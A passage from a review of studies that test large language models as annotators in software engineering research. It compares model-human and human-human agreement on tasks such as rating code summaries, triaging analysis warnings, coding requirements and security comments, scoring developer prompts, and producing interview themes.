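Replacing one human rater with a model hardly changes agreement, because no pair of raters consists of two models. Replacing two raises agreement by more than half, although the meaning of "concise" is no clearer. With two models, the researcher also loses most of the information about how much people differ.

Ahmed and colleagues also considered replacing all the human raters on items where GPT-4 was very confident. They compared its answers with those of the majority of raters. Confident answers matched the majority more often, but some of the most confident 10% were still wrong. The function pairs were the only items for which they found a confidence level above which GPT-4 consistently agreed with the majority. They concluded that the models of the time could not replace all raters. According to Jones, Treude says that other researchers sometimes read the paper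 as support for full replacement, which its authors "explicitly caution against".

### Classifying research papers

Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026) gave a model a larger role in *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, a November 2026 study of how AI has changed software engineering research. They collected 4,790 papers, which were all the research papers from three leading conferences between 2018 and 2026 except one conference's 2026 papers, which were not yet out. A model labelled each paper, mainly from its title and abstract, with one of 22 codes for the problem it studied, such as test generation or program repair. It also gave each of the 1,939 papers about AI one of three labels for its posture: applying AI to a task, evaluating or supporting its use, or questioning the approach.

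The researchers fixed the codebook before the model started, and had it record its evidence and reasons for each paper. Two people also coded 100 papers without seeing the model's labels or each other's. Of these papers, 88 had all the labels needed for a comparison.

| Label | κ between the two people | κ between the model and each person |
|---|---|---|
| Problem (22 codes) | 0.624 | 0.640 and 0.801 |
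| Posture (3 codes) | 0.680 | 0.588 and 0.679 |

On the problem codes, the model agreed with each person more than the two people agreed with each other. It was much closer to one of them, perhaps because it applied the codebook as that person did, or because that person coded more carefully. On posture, the model did slightly worse than the human pair. With 88 papers, the margin of error is roughly 0.1 for the problem codes and 0.17 for posture, so the difference on posture could be due to chance. In a separate comparison with 350 human-coded cases, κ was 0.72.

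The task suits a model well by Treude's distinction, because titles and abstracts are short, authors write them to summarize the paper, and the coder needs no other background. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) reports a similar result for people and models labelling how research papers on language technology describe their human annotators. Agreement (α) was 0.606 between the best model and people, and 0.585 between people.

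But Saghi and colleagues let the model label nearly everything alone, and their checks cover only part of what they report. One of their main findings is that 92.6% of the AI papers since 2023 deal with problems that researchers were already studying before, but the two people did not check that label. Another is that only 4.3% of the AI papers question the approach. If the 88 papers were typical, about four of them belonged to this category, too few to tell how well the model recognises it. In describing the procedure, they also call the model only "a model coder", so the result is hard to compare with those for named models.

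Saghi and colleagues also used a single model to label the answers to a survey of researchers. When the same model relabelled 150 of the answers, it repeated 147 of its earlier labels (κ = 0.979). The team rightly calls this self-consistency, not evidence of accuracy.

### Newer models on similar tasks

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which Treude also co-wrote, comes closest to repeating the ten tasks with 2026 models. It used different data: 1,163 summaries of source code, 400 commit messages and 124 pieces of source code rated for readability. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rated every item, and the researchers compared the results with those of the best older model from each original study.

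He, Shan and colleagues also changed the human baseline by comparing each person's ratings with the median of the other people's ratings. Studies often compare a model with the median of several people's ratings but use the agreement between individual people as the baseline. That favours the model, because a median is steadier than one person's rating. On readability, the new baseline reverses the result. The older model, Mistral Large, agreed with the human median at 0.28, which is above the 0.23 between individual people but below the 0.40 between a person and the median of the others.

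| Task | One person | Best older model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content is adequate (Java) | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Summary content is adequate (Python) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Summary is concise (Java) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Summary is concise (Python) | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Summary is fluent (Java) | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
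| Summary is fluent (Python) | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit message says what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message says why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Source code is readable | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All three new models scored significantly below the human baseline on every row and were no better overall than models one or two generations older. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the older model on four of the nine rows, and the other two each did so on two.

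This is surprising for models that are much stronger at writing and analysing source code. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers reused the original prompts word for word, and those had worked well with older models. The study also tested CodeVisionary, a system in which several copies of a model rate an item separately and then negotiate a score. Using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, CodeVisionary matched the human baseline on conciseness (0.53 for Java and 0.55 for Python), where the three stronger models mostly did badly. A second system that combined several judgments from the same small model scored below zero on conciseness, so adding judgments does not always improve results.

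The measure may explain another part, because α counts it as disagreement if a model puts the summaries in the same order as people but marks them all more strictly. A few calibration examples in the prompt might correct the strictness. Some of the models' ratings may also have been better than the human ones, as in the blind test by Liu and colleagues, but nobody judged these ratings blind.

He, Shan and colleagues recommend that people keep reviewing items on which human raters disagree, rather than leaving a model to settle them. On summaries where all three people gave different ratings for content, GPT-4-turbo agreed with their median at 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement between the people was close to zero. But when the researchers put a person in the model's place and selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed, that person had a similar lead. The lead comes from selecting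 items on which the raters happened to differ, so it isn't evidence that the model judges hard cases better.

### Warnings revisited

Results on warnings are better in newer studies, but the task in those studies is to decide whether a warning is a false alarm, not whether a change dealt with it.

In *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 and three people judged 200 warnings, 100 from each of two analysis tools. The people saw each warning with the surrounding source code but not the model's answer. Agreement between the model and the human majority was 0.86 for one tool and 0.82 for the other, compared with 0.87 and 0.84 among the people. This slightly favours the model, because its answers were compared with the majority's, while the people's were compared with each other's. Agreement was still much higher than the 0.15 from 2024, but the question, the data and the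 model all changed, so nobody can say how much of the gain comes from the model.

Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) found less consistent results in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model on four sets of warnings that they had labelled by hand. For each warning, they gave the model only the relevant lines of source code and an explanation of the rule behind it. The best model's F1 score, which combines the share of false alarms it caught with the share of its false-alarm labels that were correct, ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across the four sets. Short excerpts were therefore not enough to make the task easy, which is evidence that length was not the only cause of the earlier failure.

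Differences between the datasets explain part of that range. False alarms made up 70.5% of the warnings in one dataset and 14.8% in another, so a program that called every warning a false alarm would score 0.83 on the first and 0.26 on the second. Deshapriya and colleagues conclude that models work well only for certain types of warning. Having models debate each other, or taking the most common of several answers, did not help in most cases.

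A model can achieve a high κ and still make the errors that matter most. Claude Opus 5 dismissed 49 of the 200 warnings as false alarms, but the human majority considered five of those 49 real. These five errors make little difference to a researcher's estimate of how often the tool raises false alarms, especially since they are largely offset by seven false alarms that the model missed. But a developer who relied on the model's labels might never look at those five warnings again, and each could be a bug.

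*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested whether models could help separate real bugs from false alarms in 200 warnings about parts of the Android operating system, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. Existing methods that let a model make the final decision missed confirmed bugs with all four models in the study. The researchers then limited the models to finding the relevant source code and preparing it for a precise analysis tool, which discarded a warning only if it could rule out the error. This removed between 49% and 64% of the false alarms and missed none of the 40 bugs.

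## Applying a codebook to what developers and users write

Free text is harder to label than a warning or a pair of functions. People write requirements, comments and reviews in their own words. A passage may fit several codes or none, and the coder has to judge whether a vague remark matches a code's definition closely enough. Requirements are the tidiest of these texts, since each is supposed to describe one thing the software must do.

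### Requirements, with and without examples

*From Inductive to Deductive* (Shah, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on requirements for a library system and a smart home system. Two analysts gave each requirement one label for the part of the system it concerned, such as "Loan" or "Reservation" for the library and "Sensor" or "Thermostat" for the home, which designers can later turn into building blocks of the program. The analysts first worked independently and agreed at a κ of 0.80 on the library and 0.78 on the home. The work took 74 hours, including 12 meetings to settle their differences.

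The models were GPT-4 Turbo and two much smaller open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with seven billion parameters each. They had to label each requirement with a single word that captured its main function, and some prompts also included one or more labeled requirements as examples. The table shows each model's κ with the analysts for the library system. The results for the smart home were all within 0.01 of these.

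| Model | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Shah and colleagues call coding without examples inductive and coding with examples deductive, and conclude that models are more reliable at deductive coding. But a deductive coder normally has the full list of codes, and none of the paper's prompt templates includes one. A single example reveals at most one code, yet it produced about three quarters of the gain from adding examples. It probably helped mainly by showing that the analysts wanted labels that were nouns for parts of the system. Without that hint, a model might reasonably answer "Borrowing" where the analysts had written "Loan", and Shah and colleagues don't explain whether such an answer counted as a match. The scores without examples are therefore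 weak evidence of how well models create their own codes.

Given several examples, GPT-4 Turbo came within about 0.06 of the analysts' agreement with each other. That comparison may slightly overstate the model's performance, because Shah and colleagues scored the models only against labels on which both analysts had reached consensus. The paper also doesn't give the number of requirements, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. Oddly, GPT-4 Turbo led such small models by less than 0.01. Perhaps the remaining disagreements were over requirements that fit two labels, such as a notice about an overdue loan, where a stronger model has no advantage.

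The prompt affected agreement more than the choice of model did. Longer instructions raised GPT-4 Turbo's κ for the library system from 0.64 to 0.74, and a full description of the system raised it from 0.71 to 0.74. The description mentions cataloging and loans, so it also revealed some of the labels.

### Nine codes for comments on vulnerable source code

In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, Camporese, Massacci and Gong worked with much messier text. Master's students in computer science had looked for vulnerabilities in six short pieces of source code and explained their answers, sometimes in a single word. The researchers took these 263 explanations from an unpublished experiment because models might have seen published labels during training.

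Four people each coded about a quarter of the comments and then reviewed a colleague's quarter. In the test, a model took the place of one of the four at a time. It received the spreadsheet without that person's labels and had to enter a 1 or a 0 for each of nine codes. The researchers built up the prompt in four stages:

1. The task, the background and the names of the codes.
2. A definition and an example for each code.
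3. The labels that the other annotators had given to other comments.
4. Pairs of similar comments with opposite labels, and a researcher's explanation of the difference.

With the fullest prompt, κ averaged 0.26 for GPT-5, 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.61 for Qwen3-Max. These scores cover only comments on which the annotator and reviewer had agreed, so the models had an easier task than the people did. Results varied widely between codes.

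| Code | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a variable or method | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mentions a line number | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Mentions relevant keywords | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Relates to the specific vulnerability | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Relates to security | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Mentions a possible exploit | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
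| Found no vulnerability | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Is not sure | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Unclear answer | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Many errors came from taking words literally. GPT-5 treated every occurrence of "vulnerable" as a match. One student wrote that "there is no other lines that can be assessed as vulnerables", which the annotators coded only as finding no vulnerability, but DeepSeek-V3.2 also coded it as relating to the specific vulnerability. At the third stage, GPT-5 applied the code for variable and method names to every comment.

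Other errors are more excusable. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes treated phrases such as "it is likely that" as signs of doubt. The annotators did not, though another person might have. Qwen3-Max made errors on technical words such as "debug", which is an ordinary term but also the name of a variable that the students discussed. The spreadsheet apparently identified each piece of source code only by a label, so a model could not check the code for the variable name.

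More detailed prompts helped little. Averaged over the four models, κ was 0.37 with the names of the codes, 0.42 with definitions, 0.35 with the other annotators' labels and 0.42 with the contrasting pairs. The gain from contrasting pairs (p = 0.004) met the stricter threshold that Camporese and colleagues set for multiple comparisons (0.017), but it only reversed the drop at the previous stage. They report the gain from definitions as the only significant one, although its p-value (0.037) misses that threshold. The other annotators' labels helped Qwen3-Max (p = 0.001) but hurt GPT-5's performance.

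### How far the negative verdict holds

Camporese and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably replace a human annotator on such comments. That conclusion is hard to dispute for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, as tested. Whether it holds for Qwen3-Max depends on how well people would have done, and the study has no independent human baseline because its reviewers could see the labels they were checking.

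*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of developers' sessions with coding agents, gives a rough idea of how closely human coders agree. Two people who coded 90 items separately reached a κ of 0.66 to 0.83, depending on the code. If the security annotators would have agreed about as closely, Qwen3-Max's average of 0.61 is slightly below human agreement. It would match people on two codes, variable names and finding no vulnerability, but fail on line numbers and unclear answers.

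The codebook may also have lowered the models' accuracy. Its definitions are only a few words long, and the one for line numbers is misleading. Its example comment begins "In this line" and contains no number, so a model that applied the definition literally would mislabel such comments. The code for relevant keywords doesn't list any. The annotators had worked out the codes together and could fill such gaps from memory.

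*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* includes a test of how much a clearer codebook can help. On one of its political science tasks, the researchers served as the three human coders. They had not discussed the codes, and they agreed at an α of only about 0.27. They then added clearer definitions, inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. When they coded the same texts again, their agreement rose to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Practice may explain part of the researchers' gain, but the models had no such advantage. Two small models from 2024 got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

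The set-up is another possible cause. Each model had to assign nearly 600 labels, in about 66 rows and nine columns, through a chat interface, whereas models in the blind test by Liu and colleagues coded one message at a time. Camporese and colleagues dropped several models that could not return the right number of rows, and they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for lists after it produced a broken web application instead of a spreadsheet. Even models that returned the right number of rows may have put labels beside the wrong comments. They may also have written a short program to search the comments for keywords instead of reading them, which would explain why GPT-5 matched "vulnerable" everywhere. The paper doesn't report whether either happened. Rerunning the test with one comment per prompt, the source code it refers to and a fuller codebook would show how much of the failure was due to the models.

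### App reviews and other short texts

Models have done better on some other texts by developers and users. In *User Reviews as a Source for Usability Requirements*, Wellhausen, Reinhardt and Schneider (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the narrow task of deciding whether an app review contains any statement about how easy the app is to use. They took 100 reviews each of a driving app, a supermarket app and a music program. Two people coded all 300 reviews, compared their results, improved the guidelines and coded the reviews again.

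| App | κ between the two people | κ between GPT-4.1 and their final labels |
|---|---|---|
| BlitzerDE (driving) | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Lidl Plus (supermarket) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| FL Studio (music) | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The 0.34 appears to be a mistake. The paper's other figures for BlitzerDE show that GPT-4.1 marked 61 reviews as relevant, about 48 of them correctly, and that people marked 56, which gives a κ of about 0.57. The same calculation reproduces the paper's values for the other two apps. With this correction, the model was clearly behind the human pair on two apps and level with it on the third. The human figures may be somewhat high because the two people had discussed these reviews before the second round.

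GPT-4.1 marked too many reviews as relevant, 173 compared with the 148 that people marked. The problem was much worse with the first prompt. On a test sample of 30 reviews, the model found every relevant one, but for two of the apps about two thirds of those it marked were irrelevant. Wellhausen and colleagues then added notes to the prompt to clarify their aims. After that, at least two thirds of the marked reviews were relevant for every app, although the model began to miss a few relevant ones.

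Models and people often agree more when the categories describe the technical content of a short comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) sorted comments that AI agents had written in code review. On a sample of 100, κ between two people was 0.86. Against the final human labels, κ was 0.74 for Llama 3.1 (70B), 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.38 for the small Qwen 3 (8B). *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports agreement between GPT-5.1 and people on 200 comments by reviewer bots, at 0.89 for the nature of the comment and 0.86 for its type. AI reviewers probably write more uniformly than people do, which would make their comments easier to sort.

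In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) coded 678 instructions that a user gave Claude while it built a 21,000-line program. Nearly half contained more than one request, such as committing a change and then updating a to-do list. Splitting them into single requests raised agreement between two models from 0.70 to 0.79 on a sample of 50 instructions. Leith also had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol code samples independently, looked for patterns in their disagreements, and added notes to the codebook on the boundaries between categories.

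The two models agreed at 0.81 on instructions not used in this process. One person then coded 55 requests with the finished codebook and agreed with the models at 0.71 and 0.72. With a sample that small, the margin of error is roughly 0.13, and no second person coded the requests to provide a baseline. The closest comparison is the earlier study whose categories Leith extended, in which people agreed at 0.67 on different data.

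### Scoring the quality of developers' prompts

Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, asked for finer judgments. They collected 265 conversations with ChatGPT that developers had linked to in pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's source code. Each developer's prompt got a score from 0 to 2 for three qualities:

- **Context:** does it show which part of the software is at issue and give evidence, such as source code or an error message?
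- **Specificity:** does it set out the goal, the scope and the constraints?
- **Verification:** does it give a way to check the answer, such as a test or an expected output?

Two researchers scored 80 of the prompts without seeing the model's scores, then settled their disagreements. A third researcher decided the cases they could not settle. ChatGPT 5.1 and 5.2 scored all 265 prompts. The study used weighted κ, which treats a score that is off by one as a smaller error than one that is off by two. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's reported average error and bias.

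| Quality | Weighted κ with the settled scores | Points too low, over 80 prompts | Points too high, over 80 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 0.53 | 37 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.43 | 21 | 5 |
| Verification | 0.32 | 15 | 12 |

ChatGPT almost never scored context higher than the people did. It seems to have applied a stricter standard, which a few scored examples in the prompt might correct. Its verification scores were too high for some items and too low for others, so those errors would be harder to fix.

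The two researchers also found the task hard. The paper reports their agreement for four groups of prompts, divided by what happened to ChatGPT's answer: developers used its source code (27 prompts), developers did not use its source code (16), developers received only advice (24), or the project closed the pull request without accepting it (13). Before discussion, weighted κ between the researchers ranged from −0.57 to 0.56 across these groups and the three qualities. The lowest value was for specificity in the closed pull requests. ChatGPT's κ with the scores the researchers settled on was 0.58 there, but neither value means much with only 13 prompts. The best evidence of a real weakness in the model comes from verification in the group where developers used the source code. The researchers' κ with each other was 0.47, while ChatGPT's κ with the settled scores was only 0.07.

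Sserunjogi and colleagues used these results to decide which scores to leave to the model. They looked for a weighted κ of at least about 0.40 and no strong tendency to score too high or too low. They also read cases of disagreement.

| Quality | Source code used | Source code not used | Advice only | Pull request closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | People | People | People | People |
| Specificity | People | People | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
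| Verification | People | ChatGPT | People | People |

This left 176 of the 795 scores (22%) to ChatGPT. People had already scored 53 of those for the comparison, so using the model reduced their scoring by only about 15%.

Checking each code separately is sensible, because one overall κ would have hidden how badly the model did on verification in some groups. But whether people or ChatGPT scored a prompt depended on its outcome, which creates a problem for two of the study's main findings. Sserunjogi and colleagues report that specific prompts are more likely to get source code from ChatGPT, and that developers are more likely to use the code if the prompt included a way to check it. In both comparisons, people scored one group of prompts and ChatGPT scored the other, so the differences could partly reflect who did the scoring.

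ChatGPT's specificity scores averaged 0.2 points lower than people's, so part of that difference may come from who did the scoring. The effect is probably too large for this to explain all of it, since one extra point of specificity multiplied the odds of getting source code by about 66. But none of the paper's robustness checks repeats the analysis with scores from only ChatGPT or only people.

### Are explicit features easier for models?

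Sserunjogi and colleagues attribute their results to how visible each quality is. A reader can see whether a prompt contains an error message, but often has to infer what would count as a correct answer. Camporese and colleagues likewise suggest that models can help with plain mentions of line numbers or variable names but struggle with codes such as confusion. Some other results fit this view. In *Commenting with Copilot* (2026), GPT-5.4 models labelled the comments that students wrote to make Copilot generate source code. Agreement with a researcher who had not seen the models' labels was 0.93 for the programming construct and 0.78 for the type of comment. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cites an audit in which Jennings and colleagues found that models read too much into a speaker's tone and confused hypothetical events with real ones.

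*SWE-chat* has the most direct test. It tried up to 11 models from 2025 and 2026 on each code and compared their labels with those that two people agreed on after discussion.

| Code | Agreement between two people | Best model's match with the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer asks for | 76% | 76% (Qwen 3.5 27B) |
| Whether and how the developer resists what the agent just did | 89% | 74% (GPT-5.4) |
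| What type of user the developer is | 79% | 69% (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 mini) |

Developers usually state what they want, and on that code the best model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. It was 10 to 15 percentage points behind on the two codes that depend on the rest of the session. The real gaps may be slightly larger, because the table gives each model's score with its best prompt, on the same 100 items the researchers used to compare prompts. A code that depends on context isn't necessarily hard, since people found resistance, one of those two codes, the easiest of the three. The models also had to read the whole session up to the item being coded, and the length may have caused some of their errors.

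The nine security codes provide weaker evidence that κ is higher for explicit codes. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, κ averaged 0.54 on the explicit codes for variable names, line numbers and keywords, and 0.51 on the codes for the specific vulnerability, security, exploits and unclear answers. Counting "found no vulnerability" and "is not sure" as explicit widens the gap to about 0.1, so the result depends on how the codes are classified. The requirements study doesn't report results for individual labels, so it can't be used to test this difference.

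An explicit codebook may matter as much as explicit text. The words "in this line" were in the text, but the definition given to the models did not specify that they count as a line number. *When LLMs fall short in Deductive Coding* (2025), from education research, fits this explanation. It found that versions of BERT trained on labelled examples were more reliable than LLMs, and it advises particular caution with LLMs where the definitions of codes overlap, as "relates to security" and "relates to the specific vulnerability" do. A model trained on many labelled passages can learn such a boundary without a written rule, whereas a prompted model depends on the definition and a few examples.

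In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), three models coded developers' answers to open survey questions, and their combined labels agreed closely with people's (κ = 0.87). The researchers had checked that each code was distinct and had written examples of what did and did not belong to it. However, the models had also proposed the codes, which may have made the codes easier for them to apply than a codebook written by people.

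## Producing codes and themes from interviews

In inductive coding, a model has to select the passages that matter, write its own codes for them, and group those codes into themes, rather than pick from a codebook that someone else has written. Agreement scores are a poor measure of the quality of this work, so some researchers have asked experts to judge the results instead.

Martinez Montes and colleagues used large language models to produce codes and themes from 15 interviews, each 40 to 75 minutes long, in which software engineers talked about what affects their well-being. Two researchers had coded the interviews inductively for an earlier study, before any model was given the transcripts. The models did phases 2 to 5 of Braun and Clarke's reflexive thematic analysis, from coding to naming the themes. People did the first phase, getting to know the data, and the last, writing up.

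### Three prompts

The first prompt made the model code one interview answer at a time, which kept the codes close to the text and made each one easier to trace. The researchers checked the quoted passages against the transcripts. They advise others to report the share of passages they confirmed, but don't report their own.

The second prompt included the coded passages from one interview and instructions to group the codes into themes, each around a shared idea, give each theme a short name and a detailed definition, and add subthemes where they helped. The third prompt included the themes from all 15 interviews and instructions to merge overlapping themes, split any that combined separate ideas, and rank the results by how much they explained, how often they came up and how varied the evidence was. The model also recorded which earlier themes each final theme came from.

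Each prompt after the first used only the previous prompt's output, so later prompts could not recover a remark that the first one missed. In Braun and Clarke's method, the analyst can return to the transcripts at any point.

The models were OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all in versions from 2025 or earlier. The researchers combined three of them into five pipelines.

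| Pipeline | Codes | Themes per interview | Themes across interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 2 | o3-mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 3 | o3-mini | o3-mini | o3-mini |
| 4 | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3-mini |
| 5 | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

They excluded pipelines that left out interviews or lacked a clear structure, and chose the themes from the fifth pipeline. All five pipelines started from o3-mini's codes, so comparing them can't show how much the choice of model matters for coding.

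### A blind comparison of codes

Before the theme stage, four experts compared human and model codes for 24 interview passages. For each passage, they saw the interviewer's question, the answer, and two sets of codes, without knowing which set came from the model. They chose the set that better captured the meaning and addressed the research question, and explained why. All four co-authored the paper but took no part in designing the study or writing the prompts.

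In one example, the interviewer asked how the company promotes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the engineer answered, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." One coder wrote "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and the other wrote "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". The researchers printed the two codes as the evaluators saw them, without saying who wrote which. The second is probably the model's, because it has the "-ing" form that the prompt asked for.

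The second code is also more useful because it preserves the complaint, although it reflects only the milder half of the answer and omits the blunt "They don't". The first only names a topic, so it would apply equally well to an engineer who praised the company's efforts. The example is headed "Code 5". If that refers to the fifth passage in the results, three of the four evaluators preferred the model's code.

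The evaluators chose the model's codes in 58 of 95 judgments (61%). The first evaluator declined to judge one passage because neither set of codes addressed the research question.

| Evaluator | Chose the model's codes | Chose the human codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 13 | 11 |
| Total | 58 | 37 |

A majority of evaluators preferred the model's codes on 12 passages and the human codes on six, and the other six were tied. A split of 12 to 6 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24 in a sign test). The model's lead also depends heavily on the first evaluator. Without that person, the model's share falls to 38 of 72 judgments (53%), and the passages split 13 to 11.

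The evaluators also barely agreed with each other (α of about 0.12, only a little better than chance), so they seem to have had different ideas of what makes a good code. Another panel of four might have favored the human codes.

The evaluators' comments suggest that they disagreed partly about how finely to divide an experience. They praised the model's codes for breaking experiences into meaningful parts and capturing metaphors and contradictions, but also criticized them for fragmenting experiences and overlapping. They praised the human codes for breadth and clear connections, but found some of them generic. An evaluator who wants fine detail at this stage will tend to prefer the model's codes, while one who is already thinking about themes may prefer the broader human ones.

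Martinez Montes and colleagues suggest that the expert evaluators preferred the model's codes partly because they were concise and polished, while human codes were often longer and less uniform. The model's prompt also included the description of excellent work from the rubric that the evaluators later used, whereas the human coders had finished before that rubric existed. If the model's codes consistently used the "-ing" form, an attentive evaluator could have guessed which set was which.

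The test still gives no sign that experts preferred the human codes, even though experienced researchers wrote them and the models are now well over a year old. The paper doesn't state plainly which model wrote the codes for this comparison, and it dates one run of Claude Sonnet 4 to March 2025, two months before Anthropic released that model.

### Scores for the model's codes

In a second round, the same experts rated 24 new sets of model codes on eight criteria, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). The average scores included:

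- 3.21 for explaining why a passage mattered
- 3.04 for relevance to the research question
- 2.94 for clarity
- 2.91 for potential to develop into themes
- 2.59 for the balance between semantic and latent meaning

Most ratings were "good" (3). The experts qualified the highest score, warning that a persuasive explanation could make a weak code look better than it was. Some explanations also contained assumptions that the interview did not support. Researchers who check a model's codes by reading its explanations may therefore approve too many, and would do better to read the interview passage first.

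Martinez Montes and colleagues take the lowest score as evidence that models struggle with latent meaning. The experts did write that most codes were too superficial, but the prompt may be partly responsible, because it instructed the model to code semantically. It also included the rubric's description of excellent work, which calls for both semantic and latent meaning, so the instructions conflicted. A prompt that asked for latent codes would be a fairer test.

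Nobody scored the human codes on this rubric, so the model's scores show which aspects of its work are strongest and weakest, but not whether people do any of them better.

### Nine themes

Three of the experts then rated the nine themes from the fifth pipeline. The model had sorted the themes into three tiers by importance, and the experts' scores largely matched that order.

| Model's tier | Themes | Experts' verdict |
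|---|---|---|
| High | The Team as a Protective Sanctuary; Autonomy and Flexibility Grounded in Trust; Detrimental Culture of Organizational Minimalism and Disconnect; The Burden of Performance and Workload Pressure; Proactive Self-Care and Personal Well-being Architecture | Consistently strong |
| Medium | Navigating Cultural and Identity-Based Barriers; The Friction of Tools and Physical Environment; The Drive for Meaningful Work and Growth | Solid central ideas, but less clear boundaries and some vague codes as evidence |
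| Lower | Supportive Organizational Infrastructure and Leadership | No clear central idea, and too much overlap with other themes |

The best and worst themes match Braun and Clarke's distinction between a theme and a topic summary. "The Team as a Protective Sanctuary" is a claim about what teams do for their members, and it got a median score of 3 or 4 on every criterion. "Supportive Organizational Infrastructure and Leadership" groups remarks about managers, wellness programs and company values. It scored 1 for both its central idea and its boundaries. The experts suggested making it a subtheme of the theme on detrimental culture, which covers many of the same topics from the negative side.

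If a model could reliably rank its own themes, researchers could concentrate on the weak ones. But this result comes from one set of nine themes, and the paper doesn't report whether the experts could see the model's ranking when they scored the themes.

The evidence on themes is weaker than the evidence on codes in other ways too. The paper's abstract says that the study tested the models against human codes and themes, but the results contain no comparison with human themes. The experts rated only the best of five sets, so their scores don't show what a researcher would get from a typical pipeline. At least some of the other sets were probably much worse, since the reasons for excluding them included missing interviews. The paper also doesn't report a second run of the winning pipeline, which might have produced different themes.

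### Comparing model themes with a person's themes

*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026), a study of human-robot interaction, made the missing comparison with a newer model. It used interviews with 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant as sources of support. An expert on disability in education carried out a reflexive thematic analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then analysed the same interviews, using a description of the study and instructions for each of Braun and Clarke's phases. The model coded the interviews in four batches and built its themes from the pooled codes.

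The expert's analysis and Claude's each produced five themes. The expert's were fluency of interaction, effort requirements, sensitivity to disability needs, power dynamics, and social attributes. Claude's included "Experiencing Psychological Safety and Reduced Social Burden" and "Comparing Interaction Modes", the second of which sounds more like a topic than a theme.

The researchers compared the analyses without relying on theme names by checking whether passages that shared a theme in one analysis also shared a theme in the other. The result was 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than expected by chance. Many of the expert's passages on effort fell under Claude's theme of reduced social burden, but those on power dynamics were spread fairly evenly over three of Claude's themes.

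Only one person analysed the interviews, so there is no human baseline for judging whether a score of 0.23 is low. Two reflexive researchers would probably also group the passages differently.

One of the researchers also rated six of Claude's codes and gave four of them the lowest score for interpretation. Nobody rated the human codes, and some of them might not have scored better. For example, one student said that the robot seemed lifelike, so they took time to develop a question, but the robot did not let them continue. The human code for this passage was "Lifelike" and Claude's was "Robot interrupts before user finishes speaking". Claude's code got the lowest score because it picked out one element of the passage, but the human code does too, and it leaves out the interruption.

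### From text to theory

Some systems automate the whole analysis, often by dividing it among several agents, which are copies of a model with different instructions. Several imitate grounded theory, a method for building an explanation from data instead of testing one chosen beforehand. Researchers who use it start with open coding. In axial coding, they then group the codes into categories and work out how the categories relate, for example as cause and consequence. Finally, in selective coding, they organise the categories around a central idea.

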